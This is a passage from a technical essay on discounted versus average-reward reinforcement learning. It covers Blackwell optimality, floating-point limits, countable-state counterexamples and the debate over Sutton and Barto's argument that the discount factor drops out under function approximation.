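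Denis observed this in an experiment with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal discounted value with a chosen probability. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold of about 0.847 and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs ended up taking the small reward, after about 26 billion steps on average. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the better policy, after about 100 billion steps. (Denis puts the second γ about 0.015 above the threshold, but the discount factors in the paper imply about 0.003.) The experiment shows that this failure can happen even when the discount factor is right and the algorithm's guarantee holds, but five runs on one small problem can't show how common it is.

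Denis also proposes a measure called Blackwell regret to expose short-sighted policies. It compares a policy's value with that of a Blackwell-optimal policy, using the threshold as the discount factor if the policy was learned with a γ below it. Such a policy can have zero regret, although Denis claims its regret is always positive. In his own example, staying and walking are worth exactly the same at the threshold, so an agent that starts next to the small reward and stays there forever has zero regret. Comparing the policies at a discount factor well above the threshold, or comparing their average rewards, would reveal the difference.

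### The limit set by computer arithmetic

Choosing the largest γ below 1 that the computer can store would avoid these calculations, but that γ may still be smaller than the bounds require. Computers usually store numbers in double precision, with about 16 significant digits, and the largest such number below 1 is about 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, it is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. Anything much closer to 1 rounds to exactly 1, which removes the discounting, and the sums may then be infinite. Both discount factors from the 2023 bound round to 1 in double precision, as does the one for seven states from the 2025 bound. The one for seven states from the 2026 bound rounds to 1 in single precision.

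Problems begin well before that limit, because discounted values grow with 1/(1 − γ) while the number of stored digits stays the same. If a policy averages a reward of 1 per step, its values at γ = 0.999999 are around a million, where adjacent single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart. Two policies with the same average reward whose biases differ by 0.01 can then have identical stored values, so comparing those values doesn't show which policy is better. Raising γ further makes the exact solution more far-sighted, but rounding then hides larger differences between policies.

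A Blackwell-optimal policy can be found without discounting by solving only 3(n + 1) linear programs. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe this method, by O'Sullivan and Veinott, which solves a chain of optimality equations, one for each criterion in the sequence. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* is therefore too pessimistic about the alternative to discounting when it describes the choice as one between infinitely many constraints and the limits of floating-point precision. A designer can also do the discounted calculation with exact fractions, which removes the rounding but takes longer.

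In double-precision arithmetic, there may be no discount factor close enough to 1. For the climbing problem with M = 10 and 17 states, the threshold is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. The largest double-precision number below 1 is slightly lower than that, so staying at the foot is the discounted-optimal policy at every discount factor the computer can store.

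## Infinitely many states, where no discount factor is close enough

Even the ladder with 17 states has a high enough discount factor, but a problem with infinitely many states may have none. The ranking of infinitely many policies can keep changing as the discount factor approaches 1, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply. Sennott, in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces*, mentions a natural example: queues with no limit on the number of waiting customers, which need a state for every possible length.

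### Always one more step

Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent starts in state 1. In state n it can move to state n + 1 for a reward of 0, or stop and receive 1 − 1/n per step forever. This simplifies an example from Ross's *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*.

Stopping in state n is worth (1 − 1/n)/(1 − γ). Moving on once and then stopping is worth γ(1 − 1/(n + 1))/(1 − γ), because the rewards start one step later. Moving on is therefore better when

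γ × n/(n + 1) > (n − 1)/n, which is the same as γ > 1 − 1/n².

This limit rises with n, so once a single further step doesn't pay, a longer journey doesn't pay either.

| γ | State in which the agent stops | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

(At these exact values of γ, stopping one state later is equally good.)

No policy has the best average. Stopping in state n averages 1 − 1/n, never stopping averages 0, and choosing at random gives a weighted mean of such numbers. These averages get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. No policy is Blackwell-optimal either, because stopping in state n is worse than stopping in state n + 1 for every γ above 1 − 1/n². The order of the policies keeps changing as γ approaches 1, at 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on.

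Taking the limit of the policies themselves gives a worse result. In any state n, the agent moves on once γ is above 1 − 1/n². The limiting policy therefore moves on in every state and earns an average reward of 0, although the average rewards of the policies leading up to it approach 1.

A high discount factor is still useful here. The agent's average reward falls short of 1 by about the square root of 1 − γ, so a designer who accepts a loss of 0.01 can use γ = 0.9999. If the agent must stop by state 1,001, the problem is finite and has a Blackwell threshold of 0.999999.

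The same problem arises without discounting. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the cycle in which it first takes a certain action. If the agent has a lifespan of m cycles, its best policy is to wait until the last cycle to act. As m grows, the best policy approaches waiting forever, which earns nothing. An agent that always looks two cycles ahead also earns nothing, because in every cycle it plans to act in the next one.

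In Ross's original example, which he states in costs rather than rewards, the agent can stay in state n for a while, collecting 1 − 1/n per step, and then move on. A discounted agent behaves as before, because if staying is best once, it is best at every later step too. But an agent that stays n − 1 times in state n before moving on collects more than n − 2 over those n steps, so its long-run average reward is 1. No deterministic stationary policy can match this, since it must either stay in some state forever or never stay at all. A random stationary policy can, by staying in state n with probability (n − 1)/n. *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (Fisher and Ross, 1968) gives another problem, in which a policy that changes over time is better than every stationary policy, including the random ones.

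### When every discount factor gives the worse average

In the stopping example, raising γ at least brings the average close to the best possible. Ross gives a second example in which it doesn't. The agent incurs a cost of 1 per step while it continues. If it leaves after n steps, the cost is 0 for the next n steps and 2 per step after that. Continuing forever has an average cost of 1, while leaving at any time has an average cost of 2.

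Multiplied by 1 − γ, the discounted cost is 1 for going on for ever and

1 − γⁿ + 2γ²ⁿ

for leaving after n steps. Leaving is cheaper if γⁿ is below 1/2, which is true for any γ below 1 once n is large enough. The expression is lowest, at 7/8, when γⁿ = 1/4. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore leaves after 138 steps, and one with γ = 0.9999 leaves after 13,862. Both end up paying 2 per step, the highest average cost possible. The agent with γ = 0.99 is ahead in total cost until step 414, and from then on it falls further behind at every step.

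Raising γ only makes the discounted-optimal policy leave later. The limiting policy never leaves, which gives the best average. In the stopping example, the discounted-optimal policies were nearly the best, but their limit was the worst. So with infinitely many states, neither a very high discount factor nor the limiting policy is guaranteed to give a good average reward without further conditions.

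### Two ways to average the same rewards

A discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ is a weighted average of the rewards, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. For a stationary policy in a finite problem, this discounted average approaches the plain average as γ approaches 1. With infinitely many states, the plain average may never converge.

For example, suppose the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The plain average is 1/3 after 3, 15 and 63 steps, but about 0.71, 0.68 and 0.67 after 7, 31 and 127 steps. It keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, which agrees with Hutter's general result for such blocks. A single chain of states, with one state per step, can produce these rewards. So can one state with two actions, if the policy can change over time.

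The discounted average of this sequence doesn't converge either, but as γ approaches 1 it oscillates only between about 0.497 and 0.503. The range is this narrow because discounting weights fade gradually and always spread over several blocks, whereas a plain average over T steps can stop right at the end of a long block of 0s.

Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang explain in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* that if the rewards have an upper or a lower bound, the range over which the discounted average keeps swinging as γ approaches 1 lies within the range of the plain average. If either average converges, the other converges to the same value. If neither converges, their ranges can differ, even for bounded rewards. If the rewards have neither an upper nor a lower bound, the discounted average can converge when the plain average does not. For example, the rewards 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on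 have a discounted average of (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, while the plain average keeps swinging between about 1/2 and −1/2.

Hutter instead keeps the discounting fixed and moves the starting point ever further into the future. With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the plain average converges to 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the discounted average of the remaining rewards is 0.526 before a 1 and 0.474 before a 0, so it never converges. Hutter proves that if both averages converge, their limits are equal, for any bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. With a fixed γ, the plain average converges whenever the discounted one does, but the converse fails, as this example shows.

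If the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, either both limits exist or neither does. Weighting step k by 1/(k(k + 1)) makes the horizon grow this way, and the designer doesn't have to choose γ. These weights don't solve the stopping example, though. Seen from the start, stopping in state n is worth (1/n)(1 − 1/n), which is highest at n = 2, so the agent stops there and averages only 1/2.

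### Flynn's counterexamples

Because the ranges can differ, a policy can be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 without having the best average. Flynn (1974) proved this in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* with an example that has countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. When a policy's running average reward never settles, the usual convention is to be cautious and define its average reward as the lowest value to which the running average keeps returning, or the highest for costs.

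One can build a case like Flynn's by having the agent choose, at the start, between a steady reward of 0.6 per step and a reward sequence that Bishop and colleagues analyse. Counting from step 0, the sequence gives 0 from step k! until just before step 2 × k!, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and 1 at all other steps. (Here k! is 1 × 2 × … × k.)

| k | Plain average after k! steps | Plain average after 2 × k! steps |
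|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.363 |
| 6 | 0.788 | 0.394 |
| 7 | 0.827 | 0.413 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 |

The sequence averages 0.5 under the cautious convention, so the steady 0.6 is better. In the discounted average, the 0s in block k have a total weight of x − x², where x is γ to the power k!, and this is never more than 1/4. Each block is many times longer than the one before, so as γ approaches 1, at most one block of 0s carries much weight at a time. The lowest value the discounted average keeps returning to is therefore 3/4. The discounted average is above 0.6 for every γ from 0.999 upwards, so the sequence is Blackwell-optimal even though its average is lower.

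The conflict depends only partly on the convention. If we judged policies by the highest value the average keeps returning to, the sequence would win by both standards. But under that convention, swapping the 0s and 1s and offering a steady 0.4 would create the opposite conflict.

*Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1976) compares Blackwell's criterion, Veinott's comparison of averaged totals and the long-run average. The first two are equivalent in finite problems. (This must refer to the second rung of Veinott's ladder, since averaged totals can't distinguish between policies with the same average reward and bias.) With countably many states they are no longer equivalent, and a policy that is optimal by either of them may not have the best long-run average.

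The factorial sequence also shows that a policy can meet Blackwell's criterion and fail Veinott's. Suppose one policy earns 1 at the start and whenever the sequence changes from 0 to 1, −1 whenever it changes from 1 to 0, and nothing otherwise. Its running total then equals the original sequence, and its discounted value equals the original discounted average. For every γ from 0.999 upwards, this value is higher than that of a second policy that earns a one-off reward of 0.6. But neither policy passes Veinott's test, because the first policy's averaged total keeps returning both to values near 0.5 and to values near 1.

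Flynn found fairly weak conditions under which a policy that is optimal by Blackwell's or Veinott's criterion also has the best long-run average. Flynn needed somewhat stronger conditions to make the two criteria equivalent.

### Conditions that restore agreement

One approach is to limit how much the discounted value can vary between states. Sennott explains that in a finite problem, the best average is the same from every state exactly when the optimal discounted values of any two states stay within a fixed distance of each other for all γ. Ross uses this bound as a condition for countable problems with bounded costs and finitely many actions in each state. If it holds along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, some deterministic stationary policy has the best average and is a limit of discounted-optimal policies. The discounted-optimal policies also come as close to the best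 average as desired.

The stopping example violates this condition. The value in state 1 is lower than in a very distant state by about 18 at γ = 0.99, 198 at 0.9999 and 1,998 at 0.999999. The condition holds if, under the discounted-optimal policies, the agent reaches some fixed state from any starting state within a bounded expected time. A machine satisfies this if, at every step, it has at least a 1 per cent chance of returning to its initial state, whatever the agent does.

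Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024), in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets*, use a weaker condition on how far each state's discounted cost exceeds the lowest discounted cost of any state. For each state, this excess must stay bounded along a chosen sequence of discount factors, but the bound can differ from state to state. Together with continuity conditions, which hold automatically when the action set is finite, this guarantees a deterministic stationary policy with the best average cost. The bound is not necessary, since in Ross's second example the excess grows without limit, yet continuing forever is optimal.

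Another approach is to stop the agent from drifting away through infinitely many states. Hordijk (1973), in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*, requires that the shares of time a policy spends in each state add up to 1 for every deterministic stationary policy, and that they change continuously as one policy approaches another. Under these conditions, every limit of discounted-optimal policies has the best average reward. The stopping example fails the first condition, because an agent that never stops spends a share of 0 in every state, so the shares add up to 0.

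Continuity is a separate requirement. Hordijk gives a problem where the process spends close to 1/6 of its time in state 0 under a sequence of policies, but 1/3 under the policy they approach. He also shows that both requirements hold in an inventory problem where each order brings the stock to a level within fixed limits and demand can be any size.

Kadota (1979), in *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes under the Doeblin Conditions*, assumes that each stationary policy has a finite set of states that the agent reaches from any state within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. Under a further bound that holds for all policies at once, a limit of discounted-optimal policies has the best average and the best bias among policies with that average. The best average may depend on the starting state, as it does at the two exits.

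*Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming* (Hordijk and Sladky, 1975) shows that, under two conditions, the discounted and averaged-total versions of Veinott's criterion select the same stationary policies at every level. The agent must reach one particular state from every state under every policy, and the expected rewards collected on the way must have finite bounds, as must certain repeated sums of those bounds. Many queueing and inventory models meet these conditions, including some in which the reward or cost per step has no upper limit.

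## Sutton and Barto's argument that discounting drops out

So far the agent could nearly always recognize every state and choose an action for each one separately. Large tasks require function approximation, where a few parameters cover many states, so the agent may be unable to tell two states apart or to act differently in them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss such agents in section 10.4, "Deprecating the Discounted Setting", of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018). They argue that for these agents, the discount factor γ has no role in defining the problem when the task never ends. Their main evidence is a short proof that γ cancels out of a natural measure of performance. They add that function approximation breaks a theorem on which discounted learning relies.

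### Performance without recognizable states

If an agent can identify its states, we can compute a separate average of the discounted returns that follow each state. Sutton and Barto consider problems where the states can't be identified. In the extreme case, all states look the same, and the only record of performance is a sequence of rewards with no beginning or end.

Averaging the rewards over a long stretch gives the average reward. To include discounting, one could compute the discounted return from each time step onwards. These returns will vary, and there is no reason to give any time step more weight than another, so one has to average them too.

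In that average, γ appears only as a constant factor. A reward has weight 1 in the return from its own step, γ in the return from one step earlier, γ² in the return from two steps earlier, and so on. Its total weight is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total is the same for every reward, so the average of the returns is the average reward divided by 1 − γ.

In the two-choice problem, an agent that always goes right receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 over and over. At γ = 0.5 the returns from five successive steps are 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 1.03 and 2.06. They average 0.8, which is the average reward of 0.4 divided by 1 − γ.

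### The proof line by line

The formal version averages over states instead of time steps. Write μ(s) for the on-policy distribution, r(s) for the expected reward in state s under the policy, and P(s, s′) for the probability that the policy takes the agent from s to s′. The proposed objective is the discounted value averaged over the states that the agent visits:

J = Σ μ(s) V(s)

The value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

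J = Σ μ(s) r(s) + γ Σ μ(s) Σ P(s, s′) V(s′)

The first sum is the average reward g, because it weights the reward in each state by the share of time spent there. In the second sum, one can collect everything that multiplies V(s′):

J = g + γ Σ V(s′) [Σ μ(s) P(s, s′)]

The bracket is the probability of being in s′ one step after starting from the on-policy distribution. One step leaves that distribution unchanged, so the bracket equals μ(s′). What remains of the second sum is J itself:

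J = g + γJ, and therefore J = g/(1 − γ)

For any given γ, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so J ranks them exactly as average reward does. This holds even at γ = 0, where the value of a state is just its immediate reward. The choice of γ therefore doesn't affect how policies rank when state values are averaged over the on-policy distribution.

Naik and colleagues extend the result to weights other than powers of γ. If the agent's starting state is drawn from the on-policy distribution, its state at every later step has the same distribution, so its expected reward is g at each step. If the weights depend only on the delay and have a finite sum, J is therefore g times that sum. Hutter's weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, add up to 1, so J equals g. The result doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as 1/(1 + t), because the sum of the weights is infinite.

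### The 1994 version

Sutton and Barto write that they recognized the limits of discounting with function approximation shortly after their first edition came out, and that others may have been first to point them out in print. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had studied agents that receive an observation instead of the state. Several states can produce the same observation, and the agent has no memory, so it must treat those states alike. (The paper thanks Sutton for extensive comments.)

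The 1994 paper defines the value of an observation as the average value of the states behind it, weighted by how often each is the true state. A policy that raises the value of one observation may lower the value of another, so Singh and colleagues considered two ways of weighting these values to get a single number. They rejected weighting by the probability of starting with each observation, because it gives too much weight to the start of a task that never ends. Weighting by how often the agent receives each observation gives average reward divided by 1 − γ, by essentially the proof above.

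They concluded that researchers should use average reward for problems with hidden states. They didn't prove that no other weights would work. They granted that some might, but thought them unlikely to be reasonable for every problem.

The proof, however, holds for any policy with an on-policy distribution, including one stored in a full table, so it doesn't depend on hidden states or function approximation. But with a full table there is no need to average over states, because some policy is best from every state. Averaging becomes attractive only when function approximation removes that guarantee.

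### Better in every state, worse on average

The result looks hard to square with the two-choice problem, in which an agent with a low γ goes left and gives up half of its possible average reward. Here are the discounted values of all nine states at γ = 0.5, again with five steps in each loop:

| State | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Left loop, 4 steps before state 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
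| Left loop, 3 steps before | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Left loop, 2 steps before | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Left loop, 1 step before | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Right loop, 4 steps before state 0 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Right loop, 3 steps before | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Right loop, 2 steps before | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| Right loop, 1 step before | 2.52 | 2.06 |

Always going left has the higher value in every row. Even an agent one step away from collecting the 2 does better by this standard if it goes left from then on.

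An agent that always goes left spends half its time in state 0 and half in the left loop, and one that always goes right splits its time the same way with the right loop. Averaged over the states each policy visits, the values are 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right. These equal 0.2 and 0.4 divided by 0.5, which agrees with the proof.

So left is better from every state, but right is better on average because the two averages weight the states differently. Going right takes the agent to states where a reward of 2 is close, and those states have high values under either policy. With the same weights for both policies, left would have the higher average. If all nine states counted equally, for instance, left would average 0.75 and right 0.46. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that changing a policy changes both the values of the states and how often the agent occupies them.

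This limits what one can conclude from the proof. If the task has a 50% chance of ending at each step, γ = 0.5 is a fact about the task, and left is the better policy wherever the agent starts. Ranking policies by J would still favor right, because J is calculated as if the agent had already settled into its policy's long-run pattern, and a task that lasts two steps on average leaves little time for that. The case for J is much stronger when the task never ends and the designer chose γ for convenience.

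### What the result leaves open about algorithms

A designer who adopts J as the objective can't change which policy is best by changing γ. The discount factor might still affect how fast or how reliably an algorithm finds that policy. In Sutton and Barto's terms, γ changes from a problem parameter to a solution method parameter.

Naik and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a discounted algorithm must maximize average reward whatever its γ, a conclusion they call absurd on its face. Q-learning and Sarsa don't maximize J, since they choose actions by comparing discounted values in the current state. Sutton and Barto also concede that discounted algorithms with function approximation aren't guaranteed to maximize average reward.

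An algorithm could in principle use estimates of discounted values to maximize J. Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula, which Morimura and colleagues derived in 2010, for how the average reward responds to a small change in the policy. One part of the formula covers the change in the agent's actions, with the long-run share of time spent in each state held fixed, and the other covers the change in those shares.

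Suppose the agent goes right with probability q in state 0. Its average reward is then 0.2 + 0.2q, which rises by 0.2 per unit of q whatever γ is. At γ = 0.5 the formula divides this 0.2 as follows:

- **Actions.** The agent spends a fifth of its time in state 0, where going right is worth 2γ⁴ − 1 = −0.875 more than going left. A fifth of that is −0.175.
- **Shares of time.** Raising q moves time from the four other states of the left loop to those of the right loop, whose values add up to 3.75 more. A fifth of that, times 1 − γ, is 0.375.

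The sum is 0.2, the correct value. But Dewanto and Gallagher note that algorithms typically leave out the part about shares of time, because a learner can't easily work out how its long-run distribution will respond. The remaining part is −0.175 here, which has the wrong sign, so the algorithm learns to go left. It turns positive only when γ exceeds 0.841, the same switching point as in state 0. As γ approaches 1, the omitted part shrinks to zero and the remaining part approaches 0.2.

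### The policy improvement theorem

Sutton and Barto attribute the problem with discounting to the loss of the policy improvement theorem. Suppose an agent knows the discounted values of its current policy and finds, in some states, an action that would be at least as good as its usual one if taken once before returning to the old policy. The theorem guarantees that adopting the new actions permanently doesn't lower the value of any state, and that it raises the value of any state where the one-time change was a strict gain.

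In the car problem at γ = 0.9, an old car is worth 20 under Keep and a new one 24. Trading in the old car once and then keeping the next one is worth 0 + 0.9 × 24 = 21.6, which is more than 20. The theorem therefore guarantees that trading in every time is better still. The values rise to 28.4 for an old car and 31.6 for a new one.

The proof repeats the one-time comparison. Taking the new action once, then following the old policy, is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same is true at the next step, so taking the new actions for two steps is at least as good as taking them for one, and so on. Each repetition requires that the agent can take the better action in whatever state it has reached.

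With function approximation it may not have that freedom. A problem from Singh and colleagues shows how the theorem then fails, although they use it for another purpose, to show that a random policy can be better than every deterministic one. There are two states, X and Y, which look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In X, action A brings −1 and leaves the agent where it is, while B brings 1 and moves it to Y. In Y it is the other way round, so B brings −1 and leaves the agent there, while A brings 1 and moves it to X. (The paper has R in place of 1.)

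An agent that always takes A ends up in X and receives −1 for ever, for a discounted value of −10 at γ = 0.9. Taking B once in X and then A for ever brings 1, 1 and then endless −1s, for a higher value of 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2. But the agent can't tell X from Y, so if it adopts B it has to take B in both. It then receives 1 once, gets stuck in Y and receives −1 for ever. The value of X rises from −10 to −8, that of Y falls from −8 to −10, and the average reward stays at −1. In Y the same comparison favours A, so a learner that follows it switches back and forth between the two worst policies available, even though choosing A or B with equal probability at every step would average 0.

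The same failure occurs without discounting. Under "always A" the average is −1, so taking B once earns 2 more than the average, and taking A in Y on the way back earns another 2. An agent that judges actions by average reward and bias also switches to B and gains nothing in the long run.

Sutton and Barto concede that the average-reward setting also lacks the theorem, as do tasks that end, and that with function approximation "we can no longer guarantee improvement for any setting". They know of no guarantee that a local change improves the policy when a method learns the values of actions. Such methods may also keep switching among several policies instead of settling on one, as Gordon found in 1996. The loss of the theorem is therefore a problem for discounted learning, but it gives no reason to prefer average reward.

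Policy gradient methods partly fill the gap, because each small change they make is meant to raise a chosen objective. In the problem with X and Y, an agent that takes A with probability q has an average reward of −(1 − 2q)². Starting near "always A", small steps that raise the average reward lead to q = 1/2, the coin toss, which is the best memoryless policy. The choice of objective matters because these methods need a single number to raise. Sutton and Barto recommend average reward in their chapter summary because it gives such a number, which can rank the policies that the agent can still represent.

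### One long-run distribution, or several

Sutton and Barto assume that, under every policy, the probability of being in each state settles to a limit that doesn't depend on where the agent started. Without an assumption like this, a policy's average reward could depend on the starting state. Singh and colleagues make a similar assumption.

The proof does not need the state probabilities to settle. In the two-choice problem they never do, because an agent that starts in state 0 and always goes the same way is there at every fifth step and never in between. It still spends a fifth of its time there. The proof uses only the fact that one step leaves the on-policy distribution unchanged, which is also true when that distribution is defined as the share of time spent in each state.

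The long-run distribution's independence from the starting state matters more. In a multichain problem, a policy can have a different long-run distribution for each starting state. Dewanto and Gallagher write the result separately for each starting state, and the proof still works. The discounted values, averaged over the long-run distribution for a given starting state, equal the average reward from that state divided by 1 − γ.

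With γ = 0.99, the bonus exit has the higher discounted value in the first state. But that state has a long-run weight of zero, so the one-off reward of 10 doesn't count when discounted values are averaged over the states where the agent ends up. The average is 100 for the steady exit and 99 for the bonus exit, so the steady exit ranks higher, as it does by average reward.

γ therefore cancels in multichain problems as well, but the ranking of policies can still depend on the starting state. Suppose every recruit is already in the army, with an average reward of 3 a year, or in the navy, with 2. Volunteering for overseas postings adds 1 a year in the army and subtracts 1 in the navy, and the agent's parameters force it to follow the same rule in both services. Volunteering then averages 4 in the army and 1 in the navy, while declining averages 3 and 2. Neither rule is better from both starts,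 and dividing all four numbers by 1 − γ doesn't change that. Volunteering has the higher overall average only if more than half of the recruits start in the army. Average reward therefore needs a start distribution to rank these two rules, although avoiding that need was a main reason for averaging over the on-policy distribution.

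## Restricted policies with no best member, and the replies

Averaging values over the on-policy distribution gives each policy a single score, but γ then has no effect on the ranking. Someone who wants γ to matter can return to the usual definition, under which a policy is discounted-optimal if no other policy beats it from any state. Naik and colleagues argue that this definition fails when the agent can't represent every policy. They treat an optimization problem as a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate one number. The discounted criterion instead gives each policy one number per state, and two such lists may be impossible to rank. This is why they call discounted reinforcement learning "not an optimization problem".

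### Two states that look alike

In a made-up example, states A and B alternate whatever the agent does, and the agent can't tell them apart. Action x gives a reward of 1 in A, action y gives 1.5 in B, and all other rewards are 0. An agent without memory can always choose x, always choose y, or mix the two at random. Starting from A, always choosing x yields rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which have a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ²). Starting from B, the same rewards begin one step later, so their value is γ times as much.

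| Policy | From A, γ = 0.5 | From B, γ = 0.5 | From A, γ = 0.9 | From B, γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 1.33 | 0.67 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| Always y | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.11 | 7.89 | 0.75 |
| x in A, y in B | 2.33 | 2.67 | 12.37 | 12.63 | 1.25 |

The policy in the last row is best from both states at either discount factor, but this agent can't represent it. At γ = 0.5, x is the better of the other two from A, and y is better from B. Mixing doesn't help, because increasing the probability of x raises the value of A and lowers the value of B. So no representable policy is at least as good as all the others from both states. Naik and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation with function approximation.

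Under average reward, y is better. Under discounting, y is better from B at every γ, and from A when 1.5γ > 1, which means γ > 2/3. Above that value the restricted set has a best member, so whether a restricted set has a best policy can depend on the discount factor.

But raising γ doesn't always help. If the reward for y is 1 instead of 1.5, then x is better from A and y is better from B at every γ, because 1 is always more than γ. Both policies now average 0.5. Bias doesn't break the tie, since x has a bias of 0.25 in A and −0.25 in B, and y has the reverse. With a full table, some policy with the best average also has the best bias from every state, but none of the representable policies here does.

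### No agreement at any discount factor

Singh and colleagues proved in 1994 that when some states are hidden, there may be no policy that is best from every state. In their example, the agent has a choice of action in only two of the four states, and those two look alike. The first has its highest value if the agent always takes action A, and the second if it always takes action B. In one arrangement that fits their description, A earns a reward of 100 in the first state and −100 in the second, while B does the reverse. The agent then passes through the other two states and returns to one of the look-alike states, each with equal probability. Later rewards have an expected value of 0 under any policy, so at every discount factor, always taking A is worth 100 from the first state and −100 from the second. Every policy has an average reward of 0, so all are equally good by that criterion.

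Their problem with states X and Y gives a more telling case, because there tossing a coin between the two actions is the single best policy by average reward. Action B pays 1 in X and −1 in Y, A pays the reverse, and A always leads to X and B to Y. Let q be the probability of choosing A. After any step, the agent is in X with probability q. From X, the first reward is therefore 1 − 2q on average, and every later one is −(1 − 2q)², so

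V(X) = (1 − 2q) − γ(1 − 2q)²/(1 − γ)

For γ above 1/3, this is highest when 1 − 2q = (1 − γ)/(2γ). The best q from Y is the mirror image.

| γ | Best q from X | Best q from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.472 | 0.528 |
| 0.99 | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |

An agent in X does better by favouring B, which gives an immediate reward there, and an agent in Y does better by favouring A. These preferences weaken as γ approaches 1, but the best policies from the two states differ for every γ below 1, so no representable policy is best from both.

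This supports Naik and colleagues, although in this problem an agent that used the coin toss at γ = 0.9 would lose almost nothing from either state. From X, the best policy is worth 0.028, the coin toss 0, and always choosing A −10. In the problem with x and y at γ = 0.5, by contrast, the wrong choice loses a quarter of the best representable value from A and two thirds of it from B.

### Weighting the states by where the agent starts

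One reply to Naik and colleagues is to weight each state's value by the probability of starting there. Suppose the agent starts in A with probability α and in B otherwise. At γ = 0.5, x scores 0.67 + 0.67α and y scores 2 − α, so x scores higher if α is above 0.8. Any start distribution gives each policy a single score. For finite problems where some states look alike, Montúfar and Rauh prove in *Geometry of Policy Improvement* that some memoryless policy always attains the highest score.

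Dewanto and Gallagher write the objective of discounted policy gradient methods in this form (whether the usual updates follow it is a separate question). They call the resulting policies non-uniformly optimal because they needn't be best from every state. The start distribution determines how a gradient method weighs one state against another. Shifting probability from x to y loses 1 at each visit to A and gains 1.5 at each visit to B. If the agent starts in A, its discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ²) to A and γ/(1 − γ²) to B, so the shift raises the objective when 1.5γ > 1.

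Naik and colleagues rejected this objective, as Singh and colleagues had done. They object that it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life, since the agent may never return to its starting states and may spend most of its life in states quite unlike them. At γ = 0.5, the first step alone carries half of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 458 steps carry 99 per cent of it. An agent that starts in A with γ = 0.5 chooses x, and from the sixth step onwards its total reward is lower than if it had chosen y.

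One can make this objection precise by adding restarts. Suppose that after every step there is a probability of 1 − γ that the agent's next state is a fresh draw from the start distribution. Between two restarts the agent collects, on average, exactly the discounted value weighted by the start distribution. Such a stretch lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The average reward with restarts is therefore

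(1 − γ) × the discounted value weighted by the start distribution

For a given γ, the two quantities rank all policies alike. Choosing a policy by its discounted value from A at γ = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to maximizing average reward in a world that sends the agent back to A every two steps on average. In that world, the restarts keep the agent in A two thirds of the time, so x averages 0.67 and y averages 0.5. If nothing in the real task sends the agent back to A, choosing a policy this way optimizes for a different task.

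The same equation counts against the 2019 paper's title, which says that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem. If average reward defines an optimization problem, then so does the discounted value with a start distribution, since it is the average reward of a slightly altered problem. Naik and colleagues limit their claim in the abstract to the "usual formulation", which compares values in every state, and they are right about that formulation. Their further claim that function approximation is incompatible with discounting doesn't follow, because a designer can choose an objective that Naik and colleagues dislike.

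The same distinction applies to Dewanto and Gallagher's work. On three small problems, they plot the discounted value from a single starting state for policies with two adjustable parameters. When γ is well below the Blackwell threshold, the policy with the best average reward is only a local peak, and the highest point lies elsewhere. They call the optimization "ill-posed" for this reason, although the plots do have a highest point.

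The best policy can also depend on the weights in tasks that end. Naik and colleagues see no difficulty in these tasks, because the total reward of an episode is a natural objective, but that total depends on where the episode starts. Suppose an episode consists of a single step in either A or B, and the agent still can't tell which. Then x is better if the episode starts in A with a probability above 0.6, and y is better below that. Few people would find this troubling, because every episode begins with a draw from the start distribution. A task that never ends has only one such draw, and the two sides disagree about whether it should influence a policy that runs forever.

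### Average reward can need a start distribution too

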